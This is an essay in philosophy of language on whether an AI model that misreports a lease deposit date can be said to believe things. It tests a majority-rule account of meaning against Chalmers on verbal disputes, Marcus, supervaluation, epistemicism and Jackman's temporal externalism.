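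The rule gives the right result only if the concept is indeterminate. If there are two concepts, the brother and the flatmate may both be right. If people lack information, it is too early to call the question open. If usage fixes a hidden answer, either the brother or the flatmate is wrong.

### Giving everyone the same facts

Unequal information is the easiest explanation to test. The pollster told everyone how the assistant produces its text, but people fill in what a description leaves out. Some of the 52 may have imagined a saved note of the date, and some of the 48 may have imagined an assistant that would name a random date if the tenant asked again. The pollster can ask what each person assumed, have an engineer check those assumptions, tell everyone the results and repeat the question. If 85 people then say yes, most of the split came from unequal information.

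She needs to track each person's answer as well as the total. If eight people switch from yes to no and eight from no to yes, the total is still 52 to 48, even though the new facts changed sixteen people's answers and more facts might change others.

No engineer can tell her whether the assistant has experiences, so she can ask everyone to suppose first that it has none, and then that it has some. Someone who says no the first time and yes the second is treating experience as a requirement for belief. If 40 of the 48 answer this way while the 52 say yes both times, the two groups differ about what belief requires, and learning more about the assistant won't resolve their disagreement.

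### Banning the word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a test for disputes of this kind. He calls a dispute verbal, in a broad sense, when people disagree about a sentence wholly because they disagree about what some expression in it means. His first example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish these meanings, their dispute is resolved.

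What each party means by a word is often hard to say, so Chalmers suggests banning the word. The parties then look for a disagreement they can state without it, and whose resolution would resolve at least part of the original dispute. The dispute wasn't wholly verbal if they find one, and probably was if they can't.

The brother and the flatmate would have to stop using "believe" and its near relatives, such as "think" and "is of the opinion". Suppose he says that the assistant took a date from the lease, gave it when the tenant asked, and used it to work out that 3 March would be late. She says that the assistant has no experiences and that nothing matters to it. Each accepts what the other says, and both think the tenant should check the date before paying. If they go on like this and never find a sentence to disagree about, their dispute was about the word "believe". But if he thinks the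 assistant could be to blame for misleading the tenant and she thinks it couldn't, they would be disagreeing about blame and not just about a word.

The flatmate might also say that people should keep human words for human beings. Chalmers would not count this as the right sort of remaining dispute, because it bears on the assistant only through a view about how to use the word.

He also points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it as well as on the sentence. If 100 people split 52 to 48, there are 2,496 possible pairs of opponents. Some pairs may differ only about the word, while others differ about blame or about whether the assistant has experiences, so testing one pair isn't enough to show that the whole split is verbal.

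The test can miss a real disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who gave it up might be unable to state a moral disagreement they really had. Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with words for especially basic concepts. "Believe" probably isn't one of them, since the brother and the flatmate found plenty to say without it. "Conscious" might be, so if they disagreed about whether the assistant was conscious, their disagreement could still be real even if they couldn't state it without that word.

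Some people will feel that the ban misses the point, because they agree on everything else about the assistant and still want to know whether it *really* believes anything. Chalmers would replace the word "belief" with several terms with subscripts. Belief₁ might be a state that guides what a system says, belief₂ a state that does this reliably, and belief₃ a state that also involves experience. We can then ask what each state explains and why it matters. He thinks it matters little which of them is really belief, and that anyone who wants to know can study how people use the word.

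This is persuasive when the purpose is to understand the assistant, but less so when something depends on the word itself, as Chalmers accepts it does in laws and contracts. Suppose the lease waived the late fee for any tenant whose adviser believed she was paying on time. The assistant told the tenant she had until 15 March, so a judge would have to decide whether the assistant believed this. Subscripts would help the judge see the possible meanings, but she would still have to choose one, and a 52 to 48 split among speakers would not help her do so.

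Even winning the argument about the word may achieve little. Chalmers, in *Eighteenth Excursus*, imagines someone who shows that "free will" refers to the ability to do what one wants. An opponent can accept this and still deny that free will, in that sense, makes people morally responsible. Similarly, the flatmate could respond to a poll of 90 to 10 by agreeing to say that the assistant believes things, while adding that believing is a smaller achievement than she had supposed.

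### One concept or two

Banning the word doesn't show whether the brother and the flatmate share a concept. Chalmers changes the squirrel example so that both parties use "go round" to mean whatever their community means by it. They then share a concept, and one of them is wrong about what it covers, but the dispute is still verbal and just as pointless.

So the pollster might ask the two of them whether they think they disagree. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* holds that what a dispute is about depends heavily on the interests and intentions of the people in it, so they are reasonable people to ask. If both say they are just using the word differently, there are probably two concepts. If both say the case could go either way, there is probably one indeterminate concept.

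The two sides would most likely answer that one of them is wrong. This is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that each expects the community to take their side. In the squirrel example, the community had a single meaning they could rely on, but a community divided 52 to 48 seems to have no such meaning.

Asking everyone again a month later would give better evidence. If the concept leaves the case open and each person's answer is close to a coin toss, only about half of the hundred will repeat their earlier answers, although the total may again be 52 to 48. If there are two concepts, nearly everyone should repeat their answer, and the same people should take the same sides on similar machines, such as Schwitzgebel's nursing robot. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people may remember what they said and stick to it. The pollster should therefore change the names and dates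 in the story.

### Senses of "belief"

There are reasons apart from AI to think that "belief" has more than one sense. The philosopher Eric Marcus argues in *‘Belief’ and Belief* that the word is polysemous, which means that it has several related senses, unlike "bank", whose senses are unrelated. "Healthy" is also polysemous, since we use it to describe people, diets and appetites.

A believer in what Marcus calls the knowledge-minus sense is in a state that she can't tell apart from knowledge. A believer in the weak sense acts on a claim while accepting that she doesn't know it to be true. Marcus imagines that Jana has shot someone and tells a prosecutor that she believed the gun was empty. The prosecutor takes her to mean the weak sense and asks why she didn't check again if she merely believed it. Jana, who meant the knowledge-minus sense, explains that she felt no need to because she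 thought she had just examined the gun carefully, when she had actually examined a different one.

Marcus is replying to John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, who hold that "believe" has only one sense, a weak one. They point out that "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" sounds fine, whereas "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" does not. They add that if there were a strong sense too, we could say that someone is of the opinion that it's raining but doesn't believe it, which we can't. Marcus thinks Jana's conversation shows how the two senses can differ. But Hawthorne and his colleagues could say that the prosecutor only drew a conclusion from her choice of words. People who are sure of something usually say "I knew", so "I believed" suggests doubt even if doubt isn't part of its meaning. Marcus answers this sort of explanation by saying that a suggestion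 people make often enough can become a new sense of the word.

Whoever is right, the distinction doesn't explain the split over the lease, because the flatmate thinks the assistant had no belief about the date, sure or unsure.

Marcus makes a second, more controversial claim that would explain the split better. He thinks "belief" refers to different states in people and in other animals. A dog may go to the door because it believes that Jones is home. When a person believes this, she also understands that she would be mistaken if Jones were out, and that she must reject anything incompatible with his being home. Marcus compares the two uses of "belief" to the uses of "tail" for a living rat and a toy one. Even with a real rat's tail glued on, the toy wouldn't have a tail in the sense that the rat does. Perhaps the 52 use "belief" as people do when talking about dogs, and the 48 use it as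 people do when talking about each other.

A pollster can check this by asking the 48 whether the dog believes that Jones is home. If most of them say yes, they are willing to use the less demanding sense, and some other difference between the dog and the assistant must explain their verdict. They may think that a believer has to be alive or have experiences. If most of them say no, the explanation looks much better. Marcus's theory doesn't imply that the assistant lacks human belief, because it doesn't determine which beings are rational. The brother could try to show that the assistant recognises that the deposit can't be due on both 1 March and 15 March, though this is harder to show because the assistant gave both dates.

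### Making the word precise in several ways

If the evidence points to one indeterminate concept, many sentences about belief are still true or false. Supervaluation is a method for working out which. We consider every precise definition of "belief" that fits the clear cases. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these definitions, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

Suppose there are three admissible ways to make "believes" precise:

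- Someone believes₁ a claim if she states it when asked and draws at least one correct conclusion from it.
- She believes₂ it if she also gives the same answer to at least nine out of ten rewordings of the question.
- She believes₃ it if she meets both of these conditions and has experiences.

Suppose also that the assistant gives 1 March for seven out of ten rewordings and has no experiences, and that the tenant has now read the clause herself and meets all the conditions.

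| Sentence | believes₁ | believes₂ | believes₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant believes the deposit is due on 1 March | True | True | True | True |
| The assistant believes it is due on 1 May | False | False | False | False |
| The assistant believes it is due on 1 March | True | False | False | Neither |
| If the assistant believes it is due on 1 March, so does the tenant | True | True | True | True |
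| Either the assistant believes it is due on 1 March, or it doesn't | True | True | True | True |

The conditional sentence is useful because it rules out counting the assistant as a believer while leaving out the tenant, even though the assistant's case is open. The last sentence is stranger because it is true that the assistant either believes it or doesn't, although neither half is true. Defenders of supervaluation accept this because it lets them keep the ordinary laws of logic. Critics object that a true "either… or" statement should have at least one true half.

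The results also depend on which definitions are allowed. If everyone dropped believes₂ and believes₃, the brother would be right. The table can't show whether people should drop them, because it takes the list of definitions as given.

### An answer that nobody can find

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that every statement of this kind is either true or false. On his view, called epistemicism, a man who is losing his hair becomes bald at an exact point, but nobody can know where that point is. He takes borderline cases to be those in which we cannot know whether the word applies.

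In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, Williamson explains why ignorance about borderline cases is unavoidable. What "bald" means depends on how people use it. If they had used it very slightly differently, it would have had a very slightly different meaning, and no speaker could have noticed. Suppose Jack is just bald enough to count, and someone truly says "Jack is bald". She could easily have said the same thing in a community with a slightly stricter standard, and it would have been false, even though Jack had exactly as much hair. Knowledge requires that one couldn't easily have been wrong in this way, so she doesn't know that Jack is bald.

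Domosławski (2022) gives a reason to think that such tiny shifts in meaning occur. Large changes in usage change what a word means, and each consists of many small changes, so it is natural to suppose that the small ones change the meaning a little. The argument is suggestive, but a large change could alter the meaning even if only some of the small ones did.

If Williamson is right, either the brother or the flatmate is right about the assistant. Suppose it is the brother. If a few thousand people had used the word "believe" slightly more strictly, the assistant might not have counted as believing anything, but the brother would still have said what he says now, so he is right by luck and can't know it.

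Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that epistemicists must give a reason to think that these sharp boundaries exist and explain why we can't find them. The argument about Jack is an attempt at the explanation. A chapter with the same title objects that the argument gives no plausible account of our ignorance across the whole borderline area, or of deliberately approximate phrases such as "roughly six feet tall".

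The existence of the boundaries is harder to defend. Henry Jackman (2004), in *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*, finds it a mystery how our use of "bald" could include a man with 342 hairs of an average length of 5.0001 millimetres and exclude one whose hairs average 5.0002. We can't even imagine which facts about usage would do this. He adds that if someone casually made up the word "bink" for a shade of pink common on houses in Bermuda, an epistemicist would have to say that the word had exact limits from the start. Jackson, in *Language, Thought and the Epistemic Theory of Vagueness*, also rejects the epistemic theory, arguing that it doesn't fit language's role in communicating how we think things are.

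The main argument for epistemicism is that it keeps classical logic, on which mathematics and science rely. Its rivals may also be no better off. MacFarlane (2019) points out in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that other theories of vagueness commit us to unknowable boundaries too, though he thinks we can do without them. Supervaluationism, for instance, seems to need a last man who is definitely bald, followed by men of whom it is neither true nor false that they are bald.

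No interview could show whether "believe" is indeterminate or has a hidden boundary, because on either explanation fully informed people may disagree forever. The chapter on the epistemic conception does suggest a way to recognise a borderline case. When two people give conflicting verdicts on a definite case, at least one must have made some kind of cognitive mistake, but in a borderline case neither need have. So if the pollster checks everything the brother and the flatmate say and finds no mistake, she has reason to call the case borderline. Whether borderline cases have hidden answers is then a question about logic and meaning that matters little to the tenant. Chalmers notes that even if "tall" has a hidden boundary, two people who agree about a man's height and everything else relevant have nothing important left to find out. The same seems true of the assistant, since neither side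 could ever cite the hidden answer in an argument.

### Where a majority becomes clear

The majority rule needs a boundary between a clear majority and a split. Treating every speaker's standard for "believes" as an admissible way of making the word precise would not remove the need to choose a number. A single dissenter would then be enough to stop a sentence from being true, and a result of 90 to 10 would leave the question as open as one of 52 to 48. To avoid this, a defender of the rule has to exclude standards that too few people share, and must then decide whether ten people in a hundred are too few, or twenty.

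Calling "clear majority" vague doesn't help much either. If she treats every threshold from 60 to 90 per cent as admissible, a result of 70 to 30 is neither definitely a clear majority nor definitely a split, and she has replaced one arbitrary number with two. An epistemicist would say that there is an exact threshold but we can't know it, so a pollster couldn't apply it.

A better defence starts from what agreement is for. People need to be able to rely on each other's use of a word. If a proportion *p* of speakers say yes and the rest say no, the chance that two speakers picked at random give the same verdict is

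*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The chance that two randomly chosen speakers agree is about 50 per cent when opinion divides 52 to 48, 58 per cent at 70 to 30, and 82 per cent at 90 to 10. For two speakers to agree nine times out of ten, nearly 95 per cent of people have to be on the same side. So with a 70 per cent majority, two speakers agree only 8 percentage points more often than they would if opinion were evenly split.

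But how much agreement people need depends on their purpose. Two friends chatting about an assistant can manage with 82 per cent, whereas someone drafting a lease for thousands of tenants would want more. So this defence supports different thresholds for different purposes, and it would be odd if the assistant believed something for the purposes of a chat but not a lease. A defender could reply that the purpose affects only whether we may treat the question as closed. That is reasonable, but it is weaker than the original claim that the majority makes the verdict correct. I don't think anyone can defend an exact threshold at which that happens. A pollster does better to report the proportions and let people judge whether the agreement is enough for their purposes.

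### If speakers later agree

Suppose that opinion is split 52 to 48 today and that by 2040 nearly everyone says that assistants like the tenant's believe things. If only present usage counts, the brother wasn't right all along, because his claim was neither true nor false when he made it, and people later made the word "believe" more definite.

Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, gives a different answer. He defends temporal externalism, the view that what we mean by a word can depend partly on how people use it later. In his example, the people of a remote island use the word "ave" for birds, which are the only things they have seen fly. What they say about aves fits "bird" and "flying thing" equally well. If they first see an aeroplane in the sky, they call it an ave, and when it lands they conclude that not all aves are alive. If they first see one on the ground,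 they say it isn't an ave, and when it takes off they conclude that other things can fly too. Either way, they think they have learned something about aves, not changed what "ave" means. Jackman argues that we should accept this, so that "ave" already meant whichever of the two they later settled on.

A supporter of supervaluation would say instead that, before the aeroplane, "Some aves are tasty" was true because it holds whether "aves" means birds or flying things, while "All aves lay eggs" was neither true nor false because it holds only if "aves" means birds. Jackman reports a similar proposal by the philosopher Hartry Field, but prefers his own view, partly because it separates what is indeterminate from what is merely unsettled. If Jackman is right, a split of 52 to 48 may show only that the question has no settled answer yet.

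He doesn't think the future causes anything in the past. If someone said in 1995 that Bill Clinton would be re-elected, the election of 1996 made her statement true without affecting what she did in 1995. A later change in usage counts only if the old usage left it open, meaning that the new usage keeps enough of what people firmly held and no rival keeps much more. "Girl" once applied to boys as well, and the later change didn't make the people who used it that way wrong. If speakers divide into two communities with incompatible uses of a word, they meant nothing definite by it before they divided. That could easily happen with "believe", if engineers settled on one use and courts on another.

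The main objection comes from the philosopher Jessica Brown. Jackman's *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005) reports her argument that externalist theories are plausible only if they fit how we actually treat language. We defer to other people about what our words cover, as Burge's patient did to his doctor. But we don't defer to future speakers or treat future usage as relevant to whether something we say now is true.

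Jackman replies that people reject the idea when they hear it as a theory but follow it in practice. In 1650, nobody could distinguish gold from platinum, and "gold" might have come to cover both metals if large deposits of platinum had turned up earlier. We still say that a person who called a platinum ring gold in 1650 was wrong. Jackman also says that if he learned that scientists would stop classing some substance as a protein three years from now, he would take this as evidence that it isn't a protein today. He wouldn't treat every change in usage this way. "Zipper" became the general word because people forgot that it was a brand name, and that is no reason to think earlier speakers were mistaken.

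The reply is weaker than it looks. Someone who trusts the future scientists assumes that they will have discovered something, and he could trust them even if the meaning of "protein" were already completely fixed. But if the islanders learned today that they would one day call aeroplanes aves, they would learn only that somebody was going to see one in the sky first, which seems to be no reason to defer to their future usage. So Jackman's argument works least well when present usage is evenly divided, which is when future usage would have to decide what a word means.

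His distinction between kinds of change is still useful for "believe". Schwitzgebel expects people to say that robots believe things because the word is convenient and an asterisk is awkward. That change would be like the history of "zipper", and even on Jackman's view it wouldn't show that the brother had been right. It would be different if people came to agree because they had noticed a conflict in their own usage and found that counting the assistant as a believer best resolved it. *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) argues that the view can be true of some natural kind terms. "Gold" is a standard example of a natural kind term, but it is doubtful whether "belief" is one.

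*Relativism, metasemantics, and the future* (2020) suggests that when people take back an earlier statement, they help to determine what they had said. By 2040 the flatmate might say "I was wrong about that assistant" or "We use the word differently now". If the suggestion is right, she wouldn't only be reporting whether she and the brother had really disagreed about the lease, because her choice, along with what everyone else said, would help to settle it.
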